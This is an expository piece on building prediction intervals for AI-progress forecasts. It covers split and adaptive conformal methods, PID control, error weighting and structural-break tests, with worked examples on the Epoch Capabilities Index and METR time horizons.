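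Errors also have to come from forecasts with the same horizon as the new one, since errors one step ahead are usually smaller than errors four steps ahead. Diaz-Martinez and colleagues describe a rolling procedure in which the forecaster fits the model to a window of past data, forecasts every step up to the longest horizon and records each error by horizon. The forecaster then moves the window forward by one observation and repeats the process. Each horizon gets its own Q, so the intervals can widen with the horizon by as much as past errors did, without a formula such as scaling by the square root of time.

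A short series provides few errors at long forecast horizons. Two years is four steps in the half-yearly ECI series, which contains only three four-step changes, of 21.3, 24.7 and 33.7 points. Any two of these share at least two of their four steps. The series is too short to contain two four-step changes that don't overlap, so it provides only one non-overlapping error, which allows a level of at most 50%.

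Random calibration sets are a further problem because they mostly test interpolation, where a model has neighbours on both sides, while a forecast has data on only one side. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) studied formulas that predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from its size and the amount of training data. For the widely used Chinchilla formula, errors were larger on the most expensive training runs than on randomly chosen runs in eight of nine data sets. In the largest published data set of language-model runs, the typical error was 2.2% on the expensive runs and 0.9% on random ones. Intervals calibrated on the random runs would have been less than half as wide as the expensive runs required.

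Bryant and Liu calibrate in the same direction as they extrapolate, from low-compute runs to high-compute ones. They sort the runs by compute and fit the formula to the lowest 40%. They then predict all the remaining runs and record the errors in the logarithm of the loss. They raise the cutoff by 5 percentage points and repeat until it passes 85%. For a 90% interval, they rank the errors and allow a 5% miss rate on each side, so the interval can extend further in one direction than in the other.

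They prefer this procedure to a bootstrap of the fitted formula. Like any confidence interval, the bootstrap interval leaves out the scatter of new runs, and it also misses any systematic error in the formula.

One of Bryant and Liu's data sets has 245 runs, and ten cuts give about 920 errors, but these come from at most 147 different runs because the procedure predicts most runs several times. Errors for the same run are closely related, so the ranks are less reliable than they would be with 920 independent errors. The procedure also combines errors from short and long extrapolations, which gives every forecast from the formula the same width in logs, however far it reaches. The intervals are therefore probably too wide just beyond the data and too narrow far beyond them. Bryant and Liu plot their intervals next to the held-out runs, but the appendix on the method gives no coverage rate.

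The same idea works with release dates in place of compute. A forecaster can fit a line to the first three half-yearly ECI scores, predict the fourth, then add the actual score to the data and repeat for each later one. The four one-step-ahead errors are 8.4, 9.6, 1.9 and 6.1 points. The largest gives an 80% interval of 164.3 ± 9.6 for October 2026, almost as wide as the regression's 90% interval of ± 10.6. All four scores were above their forecasts, which suggests that the line was too shallow as progress sped up. The interval still extends equally far in both directions because it is based on absolute errors, which leave out whether a forecast was too high or too low.

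### Pooling errors across benchmarks

A forecaster with too few errors from one benchmark may want to add errors from others. Ten benchmarks with six errors each would provide 60, enough for a 95% interval. Farmer and Lafond similarly pooled the rescaled errors from their 53 technologies.

Pooling assumes that the rescaled errors are exchangeable across benchmarks. Paul and Schaffer discuss a common model of panel data, in which each error is the sum of a component fixed for its series and independent noise. Errors within a series are then exchangeable because they share that component. But if forecasts for one benchmark are always about five points too low, its next error will resemble its own past errors more than those of other benchmarks. A pooled interval will be too narrow for that benchmark and too wide for ones that are easier to forecast, even if coverage is right on average.

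For a new benchmark with no history, the forecaster could take one error from each of the ten existing benchmarks. Ten errors are just enough for a 90% interval if the new benchmark resembles the old ones. That resemblance is doubtful if researchers designed the new benchmark because models had become too good at the old ones.

Errors on different benchmarks in the same period are also correlated. In the extreme case, all ten benchmarks have the same error in each half-year, so the 60 errors are six numbers, each repeated ten times. The half-width of the forecaster's nominal 95% interval would then be the largest of the six, and the interval would cover only 85.7% of outcomes on average. Errors on real benchmarks aren't perfectly correlated, so pooling does add some information.

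### A test on 2,217 series

Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, tested the simplest conformal interval on a large scale. The forecast is the last observed value, and the half-width is one of the larger past changes, as in the ECI example. Manokhin argues that researchers should report this interval as a baseline whenever they claim a more complex method is better.

Manokhin used 2,217 series, including road traffic, electricity use and weather, with observations minutes to days apart. Each method started with 800 observations, then made 300 forecasts one step ahead, with the outcome revealed after each. New changes were added to the calibration errors, but after 800 observations they hardly affected the width, so the interval was close to constant. Manokhin compared it with 19 other methods by their interval scores, with a target coverage of 95%.

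| Other method | Series on which the last-value interval scored better | Median score of the last-value interval, relative to the other method |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Seasonal Pools | 71% | 26% lower (better) |
| Quantile regression | 48% | 2% higher |
| RCI, a simple learned conformal method | 47% | 2% higher |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 44% | 9% higher |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 33% | 10% higher |
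| SPCI | 24% | 29% higher |

Manokhin concludes that the last-value interval matches the simpler learned conformal methods and loses only to adaptive-online and ensemble methods, which adjust to recent errors or combine several models. His full results are a little less favourable to the interval, which trailed ten of the 19 methods, including conformalized quantile regression, although some gaps were only 5 or 6%. He ran all the methods at default settings, so tuning might have widened the gaps.

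The tie with RCI supports the constant width, since a learned forecast barely improved on the last value. The losses to adaptive conformal inference and SPCI support adaptive widths for forecasts one step ahead. Better central forecasts probably don't explain these losses, because the learned conformal methods, including RCI, all used the same kind of regression.

The last-value interval covered 91% of outcomes, slightly more than adaptive conformal inference (90%) and SPCI (89%). It was 13 to 36% wider than the intervals of the adaptive methods that beat it, so those methods must have won by using their width more efficiently. All the methods fell short of 95% coverage. With at least 800 calibration errors for each series, chance can't explain an average shortfall of four points, so the errors can't have been exchangeable.

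The advantage of adaptive methods also varied with the data. SPCI beat the last-value interval on 96% of the 862 series in the largest traffic collection and on all 21 weather series. But the last-value interval did better on 71% of 207 Los Angeles traffic series.

The constant width failed at longer forecast horizons. On six seasonal data sets, with forecasts up to 24 or 30 steps ahead, nominal 95% intervals covered only 76% of outcomes, and the method ranked last of eight on a score for the whole forecast distribution. On the four hourly data sets, coverage fell from 99% one step ahead to as low as 64% at later steps. Manokhin had calibrated the width for one step and used it at every horizon, while the central forecast, the last observed value, became less accurate with each step. These results support intervals that widen with the forecast horizon, but they don't show that the width must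 react to volatility. A separate Q for each horizon would have corrected much of the undercoverage but not the poor central forecasts.

Manokhin excluded every series with fewer than 1,100 observations, so the adaptive methods had plenty of errors to learn from. We can't tell from his results whether they would still do better on a series with six changes, where even the constant width depends only on the largest error.

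## Conformal methods that adjust after each outcome

Split conformal prediction sets the interval's width from a ranked list of past errors, regardless of whether the latest intervals contained their outcomes. If progress becomes more erratic, the intervals may keep missing until enough large errors have entered the list. Several newer methods adjust the next interval after each outcome, based on whether the last interval contained it. Some of them guarantee the right long-run coverage even when the data aren't exchangeable, but reaching that coverage can take hundreds of forecasts.

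### Adaptive conformal inference

In adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the forecaster keeps a working error rate α_t alongside the target α. The interval for date t is the one that the ranked errors give for an error rate of α_t. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

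where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Suppose the forecaster has a long, fixed list of past errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. Five outcomes might then go as follows.

| Forecast | Working error rate | Interval | Outcome | Next working rate |
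|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | ±3.3 | Hit | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | ±3.2 | Miss | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | ±3.8 | Miss | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | ±4.9 | Hit | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | ±4.7 | Hit | 2.5% |

The sixth interval is ±4.5 points. If the fourth forecast had also missed, the working rate would have fallen to −3%. A list of errors can't provide an interval for a negative error rate, so the method returns an infinitely wide one, which always counts as a hit. It would take six such hits to bring the working rate back to zero, so at two forecasts a year, the intervals would stay infinitely wide for three years.

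The width can change smoothly only if the list of past errors is long. The half-yearly ECI series has six changes, and the largest, 10.8 points, sets the width for every working rate between 0 and 16.7%. Gibbs and Candès don't round the rank up to allow for the new case. With that rounding, a 90% interval from six errors would be infinite from the start. If the list stays fixed, two misses in a row would leave the width unchanged, and a third would make it infinite. Narrowing the width to the second-largest change, 10.5 points, would take 14 hits in a row, or seven years. Adding each new error to the list would make the width more responsive, but most of the change would come from the new errors rather than from adjusting the working rate.

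Gibbs and Candès tested the method on much longer series. They predicted the daily squared returns of 12 stocks with a GARCH model, using the latest 1,250 trading days to fit the model and rank the errors. They compared the method's coverage over 500-day windows with that of a method whose working rate stayed at 10%. They highlighted four stocks because the fixed rate clearly failed on them, and the adaptive method's coverage on these stocks stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The fixed-rate intervals for Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method also did well on the other eight stocks.

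In a second test, they predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 election, with eastern counties reporting first. Coverage with the fixed rate dropped whenever counties in a new time zone began reporting, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%.

### What the guarantee says about a short series

The guarantee follows from the update rule. Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows that the number of misses beyond αT equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ. The working rate can never fall below −γ, because an infinite interval can't miss, and for a similar reason it can't rise above 1 + γ. The average miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most

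(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a 10% target, α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T. After 20 outcomes it is 0.95, which is almost no constraint because a miss rate always lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 0.05 only after 380 outcomes, or 190 years of half-yearly forecasts. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, reaching 0.05 would take 3,620 outcomes.

Most of this looseness concerns intervals that are too wide. The same algebra gives a tighter limit on the number of misses. A forecast can miss only while the working rate is at least zero, so one miss can push the rate no lower than −4.5%. At most four of the first 20 outcomes can therefore fall outside their intervals. But the method enforces this limit by issuing infinite intervals. For example, if the first three forecasts miss, the next seven intervals are infinite. A forecaster who caps the width to avoid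 this loses the guarantee.

The method typically performs better than this bound, which Gibbs and Candès call roughly tight for the worst case just after the start. They also work out the method's average behaviour in an idealised example where past errors are too small, so that a nominal 98% interval is needed to cover 90% of outcomes. Constant nominal 90% intervals would then miss 17.3% of the time. With γ = 0.05, the adaptive method would miss 14.9% of the first 20 outcomes on average and 11.6% of the first 100. With γ = 0.005, it would still miss 17.0% of the first 20, barely fewer than the constant intervals.

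After this initial period, if conditions change slowly, the average miss rate settles about as fast as it would if misses were independent. Gibbs and Candès prove this for a model in which the data switch between hidden states. For independent misses at a 10% rate, the typical deviation is 6.7 percentage points after 20 outcomes and 1.5 points after 380. With 20 outcomes, the error is therefore likely to be far smaller than the 95 points that the bound allows, but coverage could still differ from 90% by several points.

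A larger step corrects the rate faster but also makes the width fluctuate more. According to the theory, the best step is larger when conditions change faster, but a forecaster with six changes can't estimate how fast conditions are changing.

### Quantile tracking and PID control

Quantile tracking changes the width directly, without going through an error rate. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, write the update as

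q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where q_t is the half-width and η the step, now measured in points. With η = 1 and a 10% target, a miss adds 0.9 points and a hit removes 0.1. Starting from ±3.3, the five outcomes in the table above would give half-widths of 3.2, 4.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 points.

The method uses only the hits and misses, and its intervals never become infinite, but its guarantee requires that errors have some upper limit b, which the forecaster doesn't need to know. With a fixed step size η, the average miss rate after T outcomes differs from the target by at most (b + η)/(ηT). Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step to a tenth of the largest recent error. If a fixed step were a tenth of b, the bound would be 11/T, or 0.55 after 20 outcomes and 0.05 after 220.

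They compared the two methods on Amazon's daily share price from 2006 to 2014. With the usual step sizes, coverage from both methods drifted above and below 90%, and adaptive conformal inference generally drifted further. Larger steps kept coverage close to 90% for both, but adaptive conformal inference then often produced infinite intervals.

Quantile tracking is one part of conformal PID control, named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use to hold, say, a temperature at a set level. The full rule is

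q_{t+1} = q̂_{t+1} + r_t(sum of all past err_i − α).

The integral part, r_t, widens the interval when accumulated misses exceed the target, by an amount that rises steeply with the excess. The term q̂_{t+1} can be the width from quantile tracking or a forecast of the next interval's required width, made by a model that Angelopoulos and colleagues call a scorecaster. Long-run coverage holds for any scorecaster, however poor, because the integral part eventually corrects its mistakes. It holds even when errors have no upper limit, provided that r_t can become infinite.

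A scorecaster can widen an interval before the first miss. The paper's example forecasts weekly COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with a target coverage of 80%. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble forecast missed in 8 of 10 weeks, and the corrected intervals missed in 3. The scorecaster used data from all 50 states, most of which had their winter waves at about the same time. If the errors contain no predictable pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise, which can make coverage or width less stable. A forecaster can't tell from six changes whether there is a pattern.

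*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers with different settings, because the settings affect how a controller responds after a regime change, and no single setting chosen in advance suits every situation.

### Weighting, refreshing and predicting the errors

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) weights past errors instead of reacting to misses. The forecaster fixes the weights in advance, usually giving recent errors more weight, and the new case gets a weight of 1. If error i has weight w_i, its share of the total is w_i/(1 + Σw). The half-width is the smallest error at which the combined share of all errors up to that size reaches 1 − α.

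*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the guarantee as a formula. Coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ (share of error i) × d_i,

where d_i measures, from 0 to 1, how much the joint distribution of the data would change if case i and the new case swapped places. For exchangeable data every d_i is zero, so the weights cost no coverage. If errors from an earlier period hold 20% of the weight and tell us nothing about the present, they can reduce coverage by up to 20 percentage points. Nobody knows the d_i in practice, so the formula explains why recent errors deserve more weight but doesn't tell a forecaster what coverage to expect.

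Weighting past errors also increases the number needed for a finite interval. A 90% interval is finite only if the weights of the past errors add up to at least 9. If every error has weight 1, nine errors are enough. If the latest error has weight 1 and each earlier one has 0.9 times the weight of the error after it, 22 are needed. With a factor of 0.8, the weights never add up to more than 5, so no amount of data gives a finite 90% interval.

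EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals, updates the list of errors as outcomes arrive, replacing the oldest errors with new ones. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, fit many copies of the forecasting model, each to a random resample of the training data. They calculate the error for each training case by combining only the copies fitted without that case, so they don't need a separate calibration set.

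Coverage is approximately correct for long series if the error distribution stays the same, the dependence between errors fades quickly and the model converges on the truth. These assumptions are much stronger than those of adaptive conformal inference. For exchangeable data, a modified version guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, which is 80% for a nominal 90% interval.

At any given time, EnbPI uses the same width for every forecast, even if the latest errors suggest that the next error will be large. Xu and Xie (2022), in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, address this with SPCI, which uses quantile regression to predict the range of the next error from the latest ones. The interval can therefore widen after a run of large errors and can extend further above the forecast than below it. Its coverage approaches the target in each situation, not just on average,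 but only as the series grows long and if the quantile regression becomes accurate.

### Waiting for the outcome

All these methods adjust their intervals only after an outcome is known. When the forecast is for next year, the forecaster keeps issuing intervals until then without knowing whether the first one contained the outcome. Gibbs and Candès named delayed outcomes as an open problem in 2021.

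Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, deal with a delay of five days. They take the 5th and 95th percentiles of a weather model's many simulated outcomes and move both ends outward by a padding c_t. In the basic version of their method, the padding follows

c_{t+5} = c_{t+4} + η(err_t − α).

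Suppose the forecast issued on 1 June for 6 June misses. The forecasts issued on 2 to 5 June have already gone out, so the one issued on 6 June is the first with the extra padding. For a delay of τ steps, the paper proves that the average miss rate differs from the target by at most (b + τη)/(ηT), where b is a bound on the possible temperatures or rainfall. With τ = 1, this is the bound for quantile tracking.

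Asch and colleagues applied the correction to temperature and rainfall forecasts from three models (GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS) for 2022 to 2024. They adjusted error rates instead of adding padding directly, and ranked errors from the most recent year. Coverage improved at the vast majority of locations, and average global coverage was almost exactly on target. The forecasts did about as well as before on a score that penalises needless width.

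The paper reports that coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, and within a tenth of a point after about a month. These figures must be averages over many locations, because after 30 forecasts, coverage at a single location can only change in steps of 3.3 points. A forecaster with one AI index faces the same limit as a single location.

A delay barely changes the bound in the formula. If b is ten times the step, half-yearly forecasts one year ahead (τ = 2) have a bound of 12/T instead of 11/T. In practice, a delay can do much more harm because long-range errors overlap. If a forecaster predicts the ECI one year ahead every month, starting each forecast from the latest score, one large jump affects the 12 forecasts issued in the year before it and may cause all 12 to miss. Under adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05, the 12 misses would lower the working rate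 from 10% to −44%, and the forecaster would issue infinite intervals for about eight years. With γ = 0.01, the step Asch and colleagues used, they would last only eight months, but a step that small adapts slowly to a lasting change.

### Two comparisons

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on simulated series, repeating each simulation 50 times with a target coverage of 90%. Each series had 900 points, with 300 used to fit a simple model, 300 to calibrate the intervals and 300 to test them. Two kinds of series were stable, one had changing volatility, and one shifted upward by one standard deviation of its noise at the start of the test.

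On the stable and volatile series, ordinary split conformal prediction, adaptive conformal inference, the weighted methods and EnbPI all covered about 90% of outcomes. EnbPI had the widest intervals, and the others had similar widths. Only a version that shuffles blocks of data covered too few outcomes. For the other methods, changing volatility alone therefore left average coverage near 90%, although the study did not measure local coverage.

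| Method | Coverage after the upward shift |
|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | About 84% |
| Block version | 81 to 84% |
| Weighted, last 50 calibration errors only | 81% |
| Weighted, exponential or linear | Near 90% |
| EnbPI | Near 90% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Near 90% |

Some of these successes are hard to explain. According to Stocker and colleagues, all the calibration errors for the weighted methods come from before the shift, so no choice of weights could have reflected it. Adaptive conformal inference reportedly succeeded with every step size, including γ = 0.001. With that step, even a steady miss rate of 16% would lower the working rate by only about 2 percentage points over 300 forecasts, too little to restore 90% coverage. It is much easier to believe that the constant width failed, but Stocker and colleagues deliberately never refitted the forecasting model,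 and a forecaster who updated the trend would have had smaller errors after the shift.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) used real data with a pace closer to that of AI forecasting: more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecast up to 12 months ahead with a standard statistical model, again with a 90% target. Adaptive conformal inference reached the target, as did a relative of PID control designed for several steps ahead, the model's own normal-theory intervals, and split conformal prediction with a separate width for each forecast horizon. EnbPI and SPCI fell short, SPCI by more.

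Sabashvili then ranked the methods by interval score. The three best were split conformal prediction, adaptive conformal inference and the normal-theory intervals, and his initial data showed no clear difference among them. On a larger set of series, split conformal prediction ranked first, followed by the normal-theory intervals and then adaptive conformal inference. He reports only ranks, so the size of the advantage is unclear, and he left all methods at their default settings. His split conformal intervals also changed slowly as new errors arrived. Still, widening the intervals with the forecast horizon was enough to rank first, and adjusting them after each miss brought no further improvement.

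SPCI did far better in Manokhin's tests, but those used one-step-ahead forecasts and gave every method at least 800 initial observations, which would take 67 years to collect monthly. Both the forecast horizon and the length of the series could explain the difference, and AI forecasts look more like Sabashvili's sales data in both respects.

### When an average hides the misses

A forecaster could satisfy these guarantees with useless intervals, reaching exactly 90% coverage by making nine of every ten infinite and the tenth empty. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference as weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

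Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods, reports 90% intervals for a series from New South Wales. Coverage over the whole evaluation was close to 90%, but coverage over a rolling window of 100 intervals fluctuated appreciably. Chance alone would typically move coverage over 100 intervals by 3 percentage points. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' test on Google's share price, adding the integral part kept coverage steady for most of the period, but coverage began to swing near the end. They attribute this at least partly to the sum of all past misses, which can stay close to its target while recent coverage is far off. They suggest counting only the misses in a recent window.

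Gibbs and Candès' stock results show that the swings in local coverage can be small, but this depended on first dividing each error by the variance that GARCH predicted for that day. When Gibbs and Candès ranked the raw errors instead, local coverage moved much further from 90%, even though the adaptive update was the same. Feedback from hits and misses therefore works best as a correction to a good volatility forecast, not as a replacement for one. Cho and Matteson found that a GARCH correction gave better local coverage than adaptive conformal inference, which supports this conclusion.

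The intervals may also miss on the most important occasions. The weather models' intervals covered fewer outcomes on days with unusually high temperatures or rainfall than on ordinary days. Asch and colleagues' correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures, but not fully to the target, and it barely helped with extreme rainfall. An AI forecaster would face the same problem if the intervals contained the outcome in ordinary half-years but missed it whenever a new kind of model appeared.

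With a short series, nobody could detect such a pattern from coverage alone. Ten independent forecasts whose intervals each have exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome have a 35% chance of no misses and a 7% chance of three or more. Two successive runs of ten, one with no misses and one with three, would look like a calm period followed by a turbulent one, but they could also come from intervals that had 90% coverage throughout.

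## Uncertainty about the shape of the trend

All the methods so far set a width around a central forecast, and that forecast comes from some model of the trend. A regression interval, for example, allows for error in the slope but assumes the trend is a straight line. Suppose a 95% interval contains the outcome 95% of the time if progress follows a line, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance that progress follows a line should expect the interval to contain the outcome about 76% of the time (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 30%).

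Collecting more data narrows the interval around the chosen curve even if the curve is wrong. Conformal intervals account for a wrong curve only to the extent that it has already caused errors. Several curves can fit the past equally well and diverge only later, so past errors may not show that the chosen curve is wrong.

### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from February 2026, shows how much the choice of curve can matter. It fits METR's results with an item response model, which examiners use to score tests. Such a model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the right and wrong answers. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The formula is the same as the ECI's, with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks.

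The author assumed that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. One standard deviation of the random part makes a task as hard as one 4.7 times as long. Models' ability follows a curve over release dates, with some scatter for individual models. METR first estimates each model's time horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates. The reanalysis does both at once, so uncertainty about each model carries over into the trend.

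The author tried four curves for ability. A straight line means a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months. A quadratic speeds up steadily, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. The four curves' scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by about 6 points at most, which the author treats as a tie. The table shows when three of the curves reach 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

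| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either level. The 125-year threshold comes from AI Futures, a forecasting group that associates it with automated coding. If a year is 2,000 working hours, reaching that threshold means extrapolating about 15 doublings beyond the best model in the data. The central dates for the linear and quadratic curves are 31 months apart, which is more than the 28-month width of the whole linear interval.

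Other choices in the model have less effect on the dates. For 80% time horizons, the author distinguishes between succeeding 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length and succeeding 80% of the time on a random task of that length. The second definition gives time horizons about ten times shorter, but it delays the date when the linear curve reaches 125 years by only 20 months. Replacing the line with a quadratic brings that date forward by 34 months under the first definition and 44 under the second. The time horizons themselves are also disputed. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar model and also used random tasks, but his 80% time horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspects that the reanalysis produced such low values because it included tasks that nobody had timed, which adds noise.

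The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as known. Korenblit, a student who read the post, allowed for error in these times. His results changed little when he assumed much noisier estimates for the untimed tasks, though he doesn't say how much wider the intervals became. METR hadn't yet explored Bayesian models thoroughly when it published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), but thought they were unlikely to move its estimates outside the published intervals. This judgement is about the time horizons of individual AI models, so it doesn't help with choosing a curve.

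A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the other curves probably wouldn't fit the early years well. The researcher expected a line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves to the longer series, and they differed by only about 3 points. However, the data had a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) that a single smooth curve couldn't follow well. The earlier data therefore didn't settle which smooth curve fit best, and they raised the possibility that the slope had changed abruptly.

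### Three starting dates for one forecast

If the slope has changed, the forecast depends on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates. For a two-year forecast, we can take Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and multiply it by 2^(730/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Forecast for November 2027 |
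|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 260 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 23, from less than two weeks of full-time work to almost ten months. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of about 120 to 600 hours and excludes the other two forecasts. Measurement error in the starting point adds only a factor of about two in each direction.

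A short window adapts better to a change of slope, but it makes the slope much harder to estimate. With evenly spaced points and independent errors, halving the number of points makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. METR gives no confidence interval for the doubling time since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report suggested a faster pace since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models.

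The gap between the full-series and recent trends remains in newer data, which include models up to April 2026. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, lists doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

### Testing for a break

A break test compares one straight line with two lines that meet at a break date. Two lines always fit at least as well, so the forecaster has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If RSS₁ is the sum of squared residuals for one line and RSS₂ the sum for two, the test statistic is

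F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / (RSS₂/(n − 3)),

where n is the number of points and 3 counts the intercept and the two slopes. With 17 points and no real break, F exceeds 4.6 only 5% of the time, provided that the errors are independent and normal and the forecaster chose the break date in advance.

Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, using the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept the date with the smallest RSS₂. This was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, were both lower, and so better, with the break. The AIC was 43.6 with the break and 48.8 without it, which implies that RSS₁ was about 1.7 times RSS₂ and that F was about 10. If Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance, the probability of an F that high without a real break would be about 0.7%.

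Searching for the date makes a false alarm more likely, because random variation could produce a bend at any of many dates. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so 5,000 dates count as far fewer than 5,000 separate tests. A standard approximation for evenly spaced points suggests that such a search raises the false-alarm rate of a 5% test to roughly 20%. The search also raises the probability for Epoch AI's result from 0.7% to about 4%, so the evidence for a break is still fairly good, but much weaker than it first appears.

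The half-yearly ECI series is short enough to calculate exactly how trying several split dates affects the odds of finding a sharp split. The two smallest of its six changes came first, which has a 1 in 15 chance if the order is random. But a forecaster who tries all five possible dates would find a split at least this sharp in 1 in 5 random orderings.

Both calculations assume that chance deviations don't last. The first requires errors around the line to be independent, and the second requires changes to be independent. If record scores follow a random walk, a few large gains can keep the series above its old line for years even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. The usual test on the scores would then find breaks far too often.

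Epoch AI also repeated the search for a break on 2,000 resampled data sets. The model with a break had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the second slope is 1.3 to 3.1 times the first. Epoch AI chose the date again for each resample, so these intervals include the uncertainty from choosing it. However, a bend that arose by chance would also reappear in most resamples, so the 90% result on AIC doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the break is real.

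Comparing forecasts is a better safeguard, since a curve that follows chance bends in the data will usually predict later data badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each of four measures, scored their forecasts of the later data, and repeated this with one more observation at a time. Separate lines for reasoning and other models forecast best at six months, the main horizon, on three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index). A single line did best on the fourth, which is based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

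Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't establish a precise growth rate. In its September update, Epoch AI estimates a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, or 28 and 12 points over two years. The six-month comparison does little to distinguish curves that separate only after two or three years.

Agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that the same measurement artefact may explain why both show an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

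### A single jump or a faster trend

In November 2026, METR reported signs of another acceleration, this time at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to internal data and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to the website Globaia.

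METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

A forecaster also has to decide whether the newest models show a faster trend or a single jump. If the ECI has jumped 5 points above a trend of 14 points a year and then continues at the old rate, the forecast for two years ahead should rise by 5 points. If the rate has doubled, the forecast should rise by another 28. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule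 that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models do raise the estimate. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models in its data. A forecaster who has only public scores may therefore miss the evidence that distinguishes a jump from a faster trend.

### When a change of slope looks like volatility

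If a forecaster misses a change of slope, the errors all fall on one side and an adaptive interval widens in response. Suppose the ECI's slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year and all new scores lie exactly on the steeper line, but the forecaster keeps extending the old one. Every half-year, the score moves another 3.6 points above the old line. The forecaster sets the interval's width by exponential weighting with λ = 0.8, and errors before the change had a standard deviation of 2 points.

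| Half-years after the change | Error | 90% interval around the old line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.6 | ±3.3 |
| 2 | +7.1 | ±3.9 |
| 3 | +10.7 | ±6.3 |
| 4 | +14.2 | ±9.7 |
| 5 | +17.8 | ±13.6 |

The interval becomes four times as wide and still misses every outcome. Half of the added width is below the old line, but every score since the change has been above it. Progress in this example is perfectly steady after the change, so a forecaster who moved the centre to the new line could have kept the original width.

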